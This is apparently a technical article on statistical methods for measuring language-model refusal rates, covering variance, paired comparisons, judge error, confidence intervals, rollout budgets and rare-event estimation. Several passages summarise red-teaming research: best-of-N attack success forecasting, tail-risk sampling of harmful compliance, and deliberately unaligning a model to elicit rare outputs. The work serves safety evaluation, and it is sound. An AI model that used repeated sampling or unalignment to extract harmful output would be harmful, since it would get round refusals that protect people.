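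A bootstrap can also handle clusters. The ordinary version resamples the prompts with replacement many times, recalculates the refusal rate for each sample, and uses the spread of those rates as the error. The cluster version draws whole clusters instead of single prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for comparing model evaluations, applies this method to groups of related items and to repeated rollouts of the same prompt.

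*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning had changed two small open models, using 30 questions on self-interest, 30 on accepting human oversight and 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each self-interest and oversight question came in six paraphrases. Clustering, the correlation between paraphrases of the same question, multiplied the variance by 0.9 to 3.0 across six self-interest comparisons.

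Small changes in rare behavior are hard to detect even without clustering. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Some published results on fine-tuned models are based on thousands of replies to only eight questions.

### Why not turn the temperature down?

Greedy decoding removes nearly all of $W$, but it can move variance from $W$ into $V$. Miller advises against it for this reason and because it changes the model's behavior. In the evenly spread example, greedy decoding rounds every probability to 0 or 1, so $W$ falls from 1/6 to zero but $V$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

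With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so greedy decoding doesn't make the estimate more precise. More rollouts per question could reduce the variance towards 1/12 at temperature 1, but not under greedy decoding, where all of the variance is between questions.

Greedy decoding would lose little precision in the 90% refusal example. If the model refused half of the coin-flip prompts under greedy decoding and answered the other half, the standard error would stay at 1.5 points instead of falling towards 1.34. Greedy decoding can do more harm to comparisons between models, because it can exaggerate small differences. Two models that refuse a prompt with probabilities of 52% and 48% barely differ on it at temperature 1, but under greedy decoding one may always refuse it and the other always answer it.

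Miller prefers to remove $W$ by reading the model's probability for the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This works when a single token determines the answer, as in a multiple-choice test. A refusal usually takes at least a sentence and can begin in many ways, so the probability of any one opening token only roughly approximates $p_i$.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

For a paired comparison of models A and B on $n$ prompts, Miller's framework gives the variance of the average difference as

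$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}_A - \hat{R}_B) = \frac{V_d + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B}{n}$$

$V_d$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference $p_{A,i} - p_{B,i}$. It equals $V_A + V_B - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$, so it is small when the two models tend to refuse the same prompts. The within-prompt terms don't cancel because the two models' random draws are independent.

The minimum detectable effect follows directly. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is

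$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

The first number is how many standard errors from zero the observed difference must be to count as significant. The second is how many standard errors beyond that threshold the true difference must be for 80% of observed differences to be significant.

The table applies this to two models that both have $V = 0.072$ and $W = 0.018$, with 400 prompts each. For similar models, such as one model before and after a small update, it assumes $V_d = 0.004$. For loosely related models, it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their refusal probabilities, which gives $V_d = 0.072$. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

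| Comparison | SE, K = 1 | SE, K = 10 | Detectable difference, K = 1 | Detectable difference, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 2.12 | 1.92 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Same prompts, loosely related models | 1.64 | 1.37 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Same prompts, similar models | 1.00 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Ten rollouts per prompt barely improve the estimate of one model's refusal rate, but they cut the smallest detectable difference between similar models by more than half. Comparing the models on the same prompts removes most of the between-prompt variance, leaving mainly sampling noise that rollouts can average out. The gain is much smaller for loosely related models, because the true difference between their refusal rates varies from prompt to prompt, and rollouts can't average that out.

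With a single run of each model ($K = 1$), the two similar models would get different labels on about 16 of the 400 prompts. Two runs of one unchanged model would differ on 14 or 15, so almost all of the 16 differences would be due to chance.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts on which the labels differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. Sixteen such prompts would have to split at least 13 to 3 for the difference to be significant, which is a gap of 2.5 percentage points between the refusal rates. The other 384 prompts still affect the size of that gap, so using this test is different from dropping prompts whose outcome never varies.

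With several rollouts per prompt, the differences are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Chandrahas offers a permutation test for this case. It randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of prompts a study needs:

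$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(V_d + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 1-point difference between the similar models would take about 3,100 prompts with one rollout each or 600 with ten. For two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, Miller uses $V_d = 1/9$ and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The correct value for that spread and correlation is $V_d = 1/12$, which gives about 727 questions.

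Comparing many models further increases the difference needed for significance. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would be expected to differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 comparisons. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points were significant when tested alone but not after the correction. Only overall scores were public, so the analysis couldn't pair results by question, which might have separated more of the models.

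### How large is the noise in real comparisons?

Wang measured both parts of the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation in answers to the same question usually contributes more than the choice of questions. In comparisons of finished models on 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random variation in answers. It was about one sixth in a coding experiment that compared two training runs started from the same model. Averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference between those runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

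Wang shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If the evaluator ignores the pairing and samples one answer per question from each model, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

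Temperature affects how much of the noise is within questions and how much is between them. On another coding test, most of the noise was within questions at temperature 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This is the pattern expected from Miller's argument about temperature.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and refusals may behave differently. Wang finds that such tests fit a model in which $V$ and $W$ each make up half the variance, but in the 90% refusal example $W$ is only a fifth of it. Wang's rule of thumb, that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score, would give 1.5 points for the similar models instead of 1.0.

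In the six self-interest comparisons in Kaplan's study, 73–96% of the variability of single replies came from the models' own randomness, 2–16% from the AI classifier that labeled the replies, and the remaining 0–25% from real differences between questions. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision far more than a better classifier would.

More rollouts would also help, at least where the two models are alike. The shares describe single replies, but Kaplan averaged 12 replies per question (six paraphrases, each sampled twice). Averaging reduces the models' randomness but not a real difference that all six paraphrases share. In the comparison with a design effect of 3.0, such differences were 25% of the variability of a single reply but would make up about three quarters of the variance of the final result. That comparison involved a drop of 43 points, which is large enough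 to detect without extra rollouts.

Wang points out that with enough samples, any consistent difference, however small, becomes statistically significant, so an evaluator has to decide separately how large a change is worth acting on.

### Checking an evaluation against a known zero

An evaluator can test the error bars by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test and first used it in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). In that study, two samples from one model on 220 prompts differed by −0.05 on the judge's rating scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The true difference was zero regardless of the judge, because any bias would affect both samples equally.

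In the drift study, Kaplan ran every test twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings. If the 95% intervals for the difference between the two runs are accurate, about 2 in 40 should exclude zero by chance. Two did on the self-interest test, one on the oversight test and none on the harmful-requests test.

Passing this test shows that the error bars describe decoding and scoring noise correctly, but a comparison of different models can have other errors that the test misses. Two samples of one model have $V_d = 0$, so the gap between them contains no error from the choice of prompts. The test also can't detect differences between servers if both samples were taken on the same one. Kaplan found that the unmodified model's results moved by up to about 3 points from one server to another.

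A short list of prompts can detect only large differences in refusal rate. The refusal part of Kaplan's study sampled 35 requests twice each, which gave a minimum detectable effect of 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. One model's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, but that drop was within the noise. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many requests, so detecting a 5-point change would have required about 170 to 760 of them.

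When a study finds no significant difference, readers need to know how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the claim involves two tests, one in each direction, each at the 5% level.

Two of Kaplan's null results are compatible with drops of very different sizes. One model, fine-tuned on data that was 75% harmful and allowed to reason before answering, scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version fine-tuned on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound on the drop is 2.9 points. The same model fine-tuned on 25% harmful data, with its reasoning switched off, scored 4.7 points lower, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so a drop of 9 points is compatible with that result.

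A tight bound also applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning switched off, the 75% version scored 30 points lower. Kaplan calculated the bounds after seeing the data, but an evaluator who wants to use a bound to declare a model unchanged should set the acceptable range beforehand.

### Error that more prompts don't reduce

The formulas so far treat the judge as fixed. Messing adds terms for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, and these terms don't shrink as the number of prompts grows. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the full ones, which include these terms, so the full errors were roughly two to three times as large.

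A larger test can make the error bars more misleading if it uses only one AI judge and one version of the judge's instructions. Messing simulated this with pairs of model responses from the website Chatbot Arena, which three AI judges scored using five versions of the instructions. The true value was the average over all the judges and versions. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge with one version did reasonably well with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and version.

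For the safety benchmark AILuminate, the three terms that involve the judge made up 73% of the variance. Messing estimates that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one version. A design with 120 times the cost would cut it by only another 5%. The shares would probably differ elsewhere. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.

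Whether to include the judge's share of the uncertainty depends on the claim. Larsen's two judges differed by 6.6 points on the same responses, far more than the 1.36-point standard error in the worked example. A claim about how often a model refuses should allow for this difference, but it needn't if it is only about how often one named judge would label the model's responses as refusals. Messing acknowledges that the wider intervals are too cautious for a fixed panel of judges.

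Comparing two models avoids most of this error, provided the judge is equally strict with both. Messing's method doesn't currently measure whether it is.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

Refusal rates are often close to 0% or 100%, where the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate is unreliable. If a model refuses all of 100 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample contains only refusals. If the model refuses 98 of the prompts, the usual interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%.

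Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using this interval for small tests. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and coverage was lower for some of those scores.

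With 100 independent prompts and a true refusal rate of 98%, the usual interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time. At a true rate of 99%, it does so only about 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of such tests contain no answered prompts. The interval's reliability depends on how many times the rarer label appears. The 400-prompt example at 90% has about 40 answered prompts, so the normal approximation is fine there.

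Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps every rate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from $\theta$ instead of from the observation:

$$|\hat{R} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

For 100 refusals in 100 prompts, this gives an interval from 96.3% to 100%. For 98 refusals, it gives 93.0% to 99.4%.

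The other option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every refusal rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible and updates on the results. After $r$ refusals in $n$ prompts, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+r,\,1+n-r)$, and its middle 95% is the interval. For 100 refusals in 100 prompts, the interval is 96.4% to 99.97%. A different starting assumption would change the interval somewhat, especially in small tests. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were mostly very good or very bad, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation.

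The alternatives to the normal approximation are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so an evaluator can use them for tests of any size without a disadvantage. Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Wang considers it applicable above about 100. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works for large tests, but they argue that there is no fixed sample size above which it is safe.

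Both replacements assume independent yes-or-no results, so they can mislead when each prompt is run several times. Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts ten times each, for 1,000 refusals out of 1,000. A Wilson interval on the pooled count would have a lower bound of 99.6%. But if the model always answered 3% of the wider population of prompts, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of those prompts about 5% of the time, and rerunning the same sample wouldn't reveal them. A safer interval for the population uses the count of 100 prompts, which gives a lower bound of 96.3%.

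Bowyer and colleagues also give a Bayesian model for clustered data, in which each group has its own success rate drawn from a common distribution. The model suits refusal evaluations that sample each prompt repeatedly, with each prompt as a group and its rollouts as the members. In their simulations, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, but they generated the data from the same model, which favors it.

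Paired comparisons have the same problem. If two models each refuse all of 100 prompts, every difference is zero, so the standard error is also zero, which would seem to prove that their refusal rates are identical. The simple Bayesian method draws from each model's Beta distribution separately and subtracts the draws, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 percentage points either side of zero.

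## How many rollouts does each prompt need?

One rollout per prompt is enough to estimate an average refusal rate if new prompts are easy to get. Estimating how often a model refuses one particular prompt takes tens of rollouts, and finding out whether it ever complies with that prompt can take hundreds or thousands. A fixed number, such as three rollouts per prompt, suits only some of these aims.

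### Estimating an average

Suppose an evaluator can afford $B = nK$ responses in total. With the between-prompt variance $V$ and the within-prompt variance $W$ from the standard error formula, the variance of the refusal rate becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{KV + W}{B}$$

The $W$ part is the same however the evaluator divides the responses, but the $V$ part grows with $K$, so it is best to run one rollout each on as many prompts as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different average, which measures the distance between two models. It also states that the rule requires more independent prompts to be available at no cost.

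Good prompts usually do cost something, because someone has to write them and check them, and a question about biology or weapons may need an expert. Let a new prompt cost $c$ times as much as one rollout with its judging. A study then costs $n(c+K)$, and multiplying its cost by its variance gives

$$(c+K)\left(V+\frac{W}{K}\right) = cV + W + KV + \frac{cW}{K}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

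$$K = \sqrt{\frac{cW}{V}}$$

Survey statisticians use this result to decide, for example, how many students to test in each school. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a university lecture, gives the formula for groups of limited size and sets the sample at one member per group whenever the calculated value is less than 1.

In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts, $W/V$ is 0.018/0.072, or 0.25. If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a rollout, the best $K$ is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$. The table shows what a budget worth 42,000 rollouts would buy:

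| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 415 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 400 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 381 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 350 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 280 | 1.61 |

The error barely changes between 5 and 10 rollouts per prompt, so rough guesses at $c$ and $W/V$ are good enough. If new prompts are cheaper, the best number of rollouts per prompt soon returns to one. At this $W/V$, a second rollout is worth running only when a new prompt costs more than eight rollouts.

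Comparisons between similar models justify many more rollouts per prompt because the variance of the true differences, $V_d$, replaces $V$ and can be very small. With $W = 0.018$ for each model, $V_d = 0.004$ and $c = 100$, the best $K$ is about 21 for each model. If prompts are free, one rollout per model on each prompt is still best.

### When the prompts run out

An evaluator with a fixed list of prompts may use them all and still have money left. Messing simulated this on 200 MMLU questions, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Spending the whole budget on new questions reduced the error only until the questions ran out. With the procedure Messing proposes, the budget goes first to questions and then to different wordings of the prompt, which roughly halved the error.

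If the list itself is what the evaluator cares about, it makes sense to cover all of it before repeating anything. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out the variance when an evaluator runs only $M$ of a benchmark's $N_0$ items to estimate the average over all of them. In the notation used here, it is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{M}{N_0}\right)\frac{V}{M} + \frac{W}{MK}$$

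The first term disappears once $M = N_0$. With a list of 400 prompts and a budget of 400 responses, running 200 prompts twice each gives a standard error of 1.5 points, while running all 400 once gives 0.67 points.

After that, extra rollouts help most on prompts whose outcome varies. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling that gives each question a share of the budget proportional to the standard deviation of its results. For a refusal label, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, which peaks at a refusal probability of one half and is zero for a prompt the model always refuses.

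In the 90% example, only about 29 of the 400 prompts give results that vary between rollouts. Running every prompt ten times gives a standard error of 0.21 points for the fixed list. Using nearly all 4,000 rollouts on those 29 prompts would reduce it to about 0.06.

But nobody knows in advance which 29 they are, so *Position* suggests running every question a few times first and using those results to divide the rest of the budget. This can bias the estimate when the first round is small. A prompt with a 90% refusal probability has a 59% chance of producing five refusals in five rollouts. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more rollouts and its refusal share stays at 100%. If the first round includes one answer, the same prompt gets many more rollouts and its share settles near 90%. Pooling both rounds therefore raises the average estimate for such prompts to about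 96%. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every prompt at least one rollout in the second round and calculating the refusal rate from that round alone.

### Labelling individual prompts

Some evaluators want a verdict on each prompt, for instance to build a list of requests that a model handles badly. Larsen tested how many rollouts this takes, using responses from Llama 3.1 8B that Llama 3.1 70B had sorted into three labels. For each prompt, Larsen drew some of the 20 responses at random and checked whether their most common label matched the most common label among all 20. Larsen also ran this test separately at each temperature, using the five responses at that temperature as the reference.

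| Responses drawn | All temperatures, out of 20 | T = 0, out of 5 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | 100% | | | | |

Based on these figures, Larsen recommends at least three rollouts per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. For studies at a fixed temperature, Larsen advises one rollout per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more at higher temperatures.

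The numbers support this advice less strongly than they appear to, because the small sample and the reference share data. Agreement reaches 100% at the bottom of each column because the sample and the reference are then identical, and it would do so even for a model that answered at random. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, one rollout drawn from a set of five matches that set's majority 69% of the time on average, but a fresh rollout would match it only 50% of the time. Comparing the majority of ten rollouts with the majority of the other ten would be a fairer test.

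The single-response figure of 92.5% also adds no new information, because it is the average stability index under this judge. If 14 of a prompt's 20 responses are refusals, one drawn at random has a 14 in 20 chance of matching the majority, and that proportion is the prompt's stability index. Larsen reads the figure as an error rate of about 7.5% for single-shot testing, which is fair for labels on individual prompts but doesn't mean that the refusal rate is off by 7.5 points. One rollout per prompt gives a correct average in expectation, since unlucky refusals and unlucky answers offset each other.

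A more basic problem is that a majority label hides how often the model answers. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 70% of the time and answers it 30% of the time. Three rollouts produce a majority of refusals 78% of the time, and 21 rollouts do so 97% of the time. More rollouts therefore make the evaluator more confident in the label "refused", even though the model answers the request almost a third of the time. Averaging these labels would also distort the overall refusal rate, as greedy decoding does, by rounding 70% up to 100%.

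It's better to report each prompt's refusal share with an interval, though the intervals are wide. Fourteen refusals in 20 rollouts give a 95% Wilson interval from 48% to 85%. For a prompt refused about half the time, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 96 rollouts. Broadwater found that failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 rollouts per prompt and suggests stopping around there, but those rates were averages over many prompts. For a single prompt refused about half the time, 50 rollouts still leave a margin of about 14 points.

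An evaluator who only needs to know which prompts pass a threshold can save rollouts by stopping early on the clear cases. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the threshold was a probability of 0.95, and the method kept rerunning prompts that might or might not exceed it. After an average of one rollout per prompt, it had tried only 26% of the prompts, and it needed an average of about four per prompt to try them all. The estimates for untried prompts rest entirely on the starting assumption.

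### How many rollouts it takes to see a rare event

Let $p$ now be the chance that a model complies with a given harmful prompt on one rollout. The chance of no compliance in $K$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

To make this at least 95%, $K$ has to be at least $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$. For a 1% event that comes to 299 rollouts.

| Compliance probability | Chance of seeing it in 10 rollouts | In 100 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
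|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, a model that refuses a prompt ten times out of ten could still have a compliance rate as high as 26%. That is roughly the largest rate compatible with the result at the 95% level, found by solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$. For $K$ refusals in $K$ rollouts, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/K}$. Medical researchers face this problem when a small trial shows no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at $3/K$. The rule is for samples above 30. It works well at 100 rollouts, where it gives 3%, but at ten it gives 30% rather than 26%.

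If a model refuses every rollout on many prompts, that result bounds its average compliance rate much more tightly than its rate on any single prompt. For example, if it refuses all 400 prompts ten times each, its average compliance rate across them is below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. But the result is compatible with a compliance rate of 26% on one prompt and zero on the other 399.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured how often such cases occur. It tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and a judge model scored the responses for harm.

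| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | With at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request even if only one of its 10,000 responses was labeled harmful, so it is not a compliance rate. It is also very sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would produce at least one harmful label for 63% of requests, even if every response were safe. The judge's error rate on Olmo's responses must have been well below that, since only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any harmful label, but it could differ for the other models. At these sample sizes, someone should read the flagged responses.

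### Repeated stress testing

The simplest way to estimate how often an uncommon failure occurs is to run each prompt many times and count the failures. Broadwater's version, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), is based on the engineering practice of running components under stress to find faults sooner. It treats each rollout as an independent trial, calculates the share that fail, and multiplies that share by the expected number of queries to forecast the number of failures after release.

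From 100 rollouts per prompt at temperature 0, Broadwater forecast about 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries for GPT-OSS-20B and 19,500 for Gemma 3N E4B. The forecast applies to queries like the risky test prompts, not to ordinary traffic, and it depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Counting only harmful responses gives about 1,260 and 5,360 failures, and adding responses that merely don't refuse changes the ratio between the models from 4 to 11. Broadwater warns that the error bars will be too narrow if responses are not fully independent, for instance because of shared server conditions.

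APST does not save money on rollouts. Broadwater puts the cost of 225 prompts at $0.95 per model with 50 rollouts per prompt and $0.06 with three. The extra rollouts help little in estimating an average failure rate, because the expected average is the same after three rollouts as after 100.

This makes one of the study's main comparisons hard to explain. Gemma got a safety score of 0.978 out of 1 in a test with three rollouts per prompt, but had a 19.5% failure rate with 100 rollouts on the same prompts at the same temperature. Part of the gap exists because the safety score gives half credit for a response that neither refuses nor causes harm. But scoring the 100-rollout results the same way would still give only about 0.88. The number of rollouts can't account for the rest, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

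### Predicting many attempts from few

Some methods need fewer rollouts but rely on stronger assumptions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SABER, which uses results from $n$ attempts to predict the share of harmful requests that will draw at least one compliant response in a larger number of attempts, $N$.

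A prompt with no compliance in 100 attempts could still have a true compliance rate of nearly 3%, but putting its observed share into $1-(1-p)^N$ gives an estimate of zero for any $N$. SABER instead assumes that the true rates follow a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It fits the curve to the counts from all the prompts together, so prompts with a few successes help to show how many of the others probably have low but nonzero rates.

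Under this assumption, the share of prompts with no compliance shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $A_n$ is the share with at least one compliance in $n$ attempts, the prediction is

$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, each tenfold increase in attempts per prompt halves the share of prompts that the model has refused every time. If the model has complied at least once with 60% of prompts after 100 attempts per prompt, the forecast for 1,000 is 80%.

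Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of two models, two judges and three automated attack methods. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points and the largest was about 6, while the obvious approach had an average error of 12.04. In a related test, predictions from 50 attempts had an average error of 2.3 points. The method therefore needs only a tenth to a twentieth as many attempts.

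In every combination tested, the true share of requests that succeeded within 1,000 attempts was between 72% and 100%, so the results are weak evidence about a model that almost never complies. A Beta distribution also implies that every prompt eventually succeeds, so if a model will never answer some prompts, the forecasts will be too high for large $N$. The fitted parameters apply to one set of requests and one way of asking, so an evaluator would have to refit them for plain prompts.

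### Borrowing a less cautious model

If a model complies once in 10,000 rollouts, a related model that refuses less may comply once in ten. Angell and colleagues use such a relative to estimate the original's rate through importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample $K$ responses $x_k$ from the related model and weight each compliant one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

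$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_k)}{P_{\text{related}}(x_k)}\,h(x_k)$$

Here $h(x_k)$ is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses from the related model are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of those 100. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 rollouts directly from the original model would probably have produced no harmful responses.

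The estimate is correct on average as long as the related model can produce every response that the original can. In practice, the related model also has to produce the important responses fairly often. If the original sometimes complies in a way that the related model almost never does, most runs will miss those responses and give estimates that are too low, with nothing in the data to show the error.

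On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary rollouts, and Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. This comparison is a weaker check for rarer events. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 rollouts narrow the rate only to between about 0.05% and 0.18%, and the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful responses. The method also needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models.

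An evaluator can also extrapolate from mixtures of the two models, made by combining their next-token scores in different proportions. Some of these mixtures comply often enough to measure with fewer rollouts. If the compliance rate is 10% when the original contributes a quarter of the mix, 1% at a half and 0.1% at three quarters, extending the straight line on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original. This assumes the line stays straight beyond the measured mixtures, and it fails if the original complies in ways that its relative doesn't.

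For much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the related model specifically to make the event more likely. Unlike Angell's method, theirs doesn't need examples of the event to start. In the tests that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training. Those tests used events that a program can check, such as whether certain tokens appear, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody has shown the same gain for refusals. The estimates are also rough. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

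Even a precise compliance rate may apply only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the estimated probability of a harmful response often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the rewording most likely to elicit harm. Someone who wants to know how a model handles a request, rather than one wording of it, should therefore use some of the available rollouts on paraphrases before running any of them thousands of times.

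## What happens when only prompts with variable outcomes are analysed?

An evaluator who wants to know whether some change affects refusals may run every prompt several times and then discard the prompts that the model always refuses or always answers. This usually makes the measured effect much larger, because the discarded prompts no longer dilute it, but the evidence for an effect stays about as strong. The evaluator gains statistical power only by moving rollouts from the discarded prompts to the remaining ones. An evaluator who uses the same rollouts to choose the prompts and to measure the effect can also find an effect where none exists.

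### The arithmetic of the filter

Suppose the change is a new system prompt, and let $d_i$ be the difference it makes to the refusal share of prompt $i$. If the model refuses a prompt ten times out of ten both with and without the system prompt, $d_i$ is zero. The same goes for a prompt that it answers every time in both conditions. If $n_v$ of the $n$ prompts fall outside these two groups and change by $\bar{d}_v$ on average, the average change over the full set is

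$$\bar{d} = \frac{n_v}{n}\,\bar{d}_v$$

The constant prompts affect this result only by making $n$ larger.

An evaluation might run 400 prompts, with ten rollouts per prompt in each condition. On 360 of them, every rollout gives the same outcome in both conditions. On the other 40, the refusal rate rises by an average of 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts. The average effect is therefore 10 points if only the 40 variable prompts are analysed, but 1 point across all 400.

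The standard error for the 40 prompts is $30/\sqrt{40}$, or 4.7 points, so the effect is 2.1 standard errors from zero (a z-score of 2.1). Over all 400 prompts, the changes have a standard deviation of 9.95 points, so the standard error is 0.50 and the z-score is 2.0. Filtering multiplies the effect by ten and the standard error by nearly ten.

In general, if the variable prompts are a share $f$ of the set, and their changes have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the two scores are

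$$z_{\text{subset}} = \frac{m\sqrt{n_v}}{s}, \qquad z_{\text{full}} = \frac{m\sqrt{n_v}}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-f)\,m^2}}$$

The second formula has an extra term because another sample of 400 prompts could easily contain 34 or 46 variable prompts instead of 40, which would change the full-set average. The subset analysis leaves out that uncertainty. The term is smaller for smaller effects, so filtering helps least when evaluators most need it. A smaller sample also needs a slightly higher test statistic to reach significance (2.02 for 40 prompts, 1.97 for 400), which cancels about half of the gain in the example.

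### Tests that ignore constant cases

Statisticians have long used methods that set constant cases aside. McNemar's test, which suits a comparison with one rollout per condition, is the simplest. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give its formula as

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

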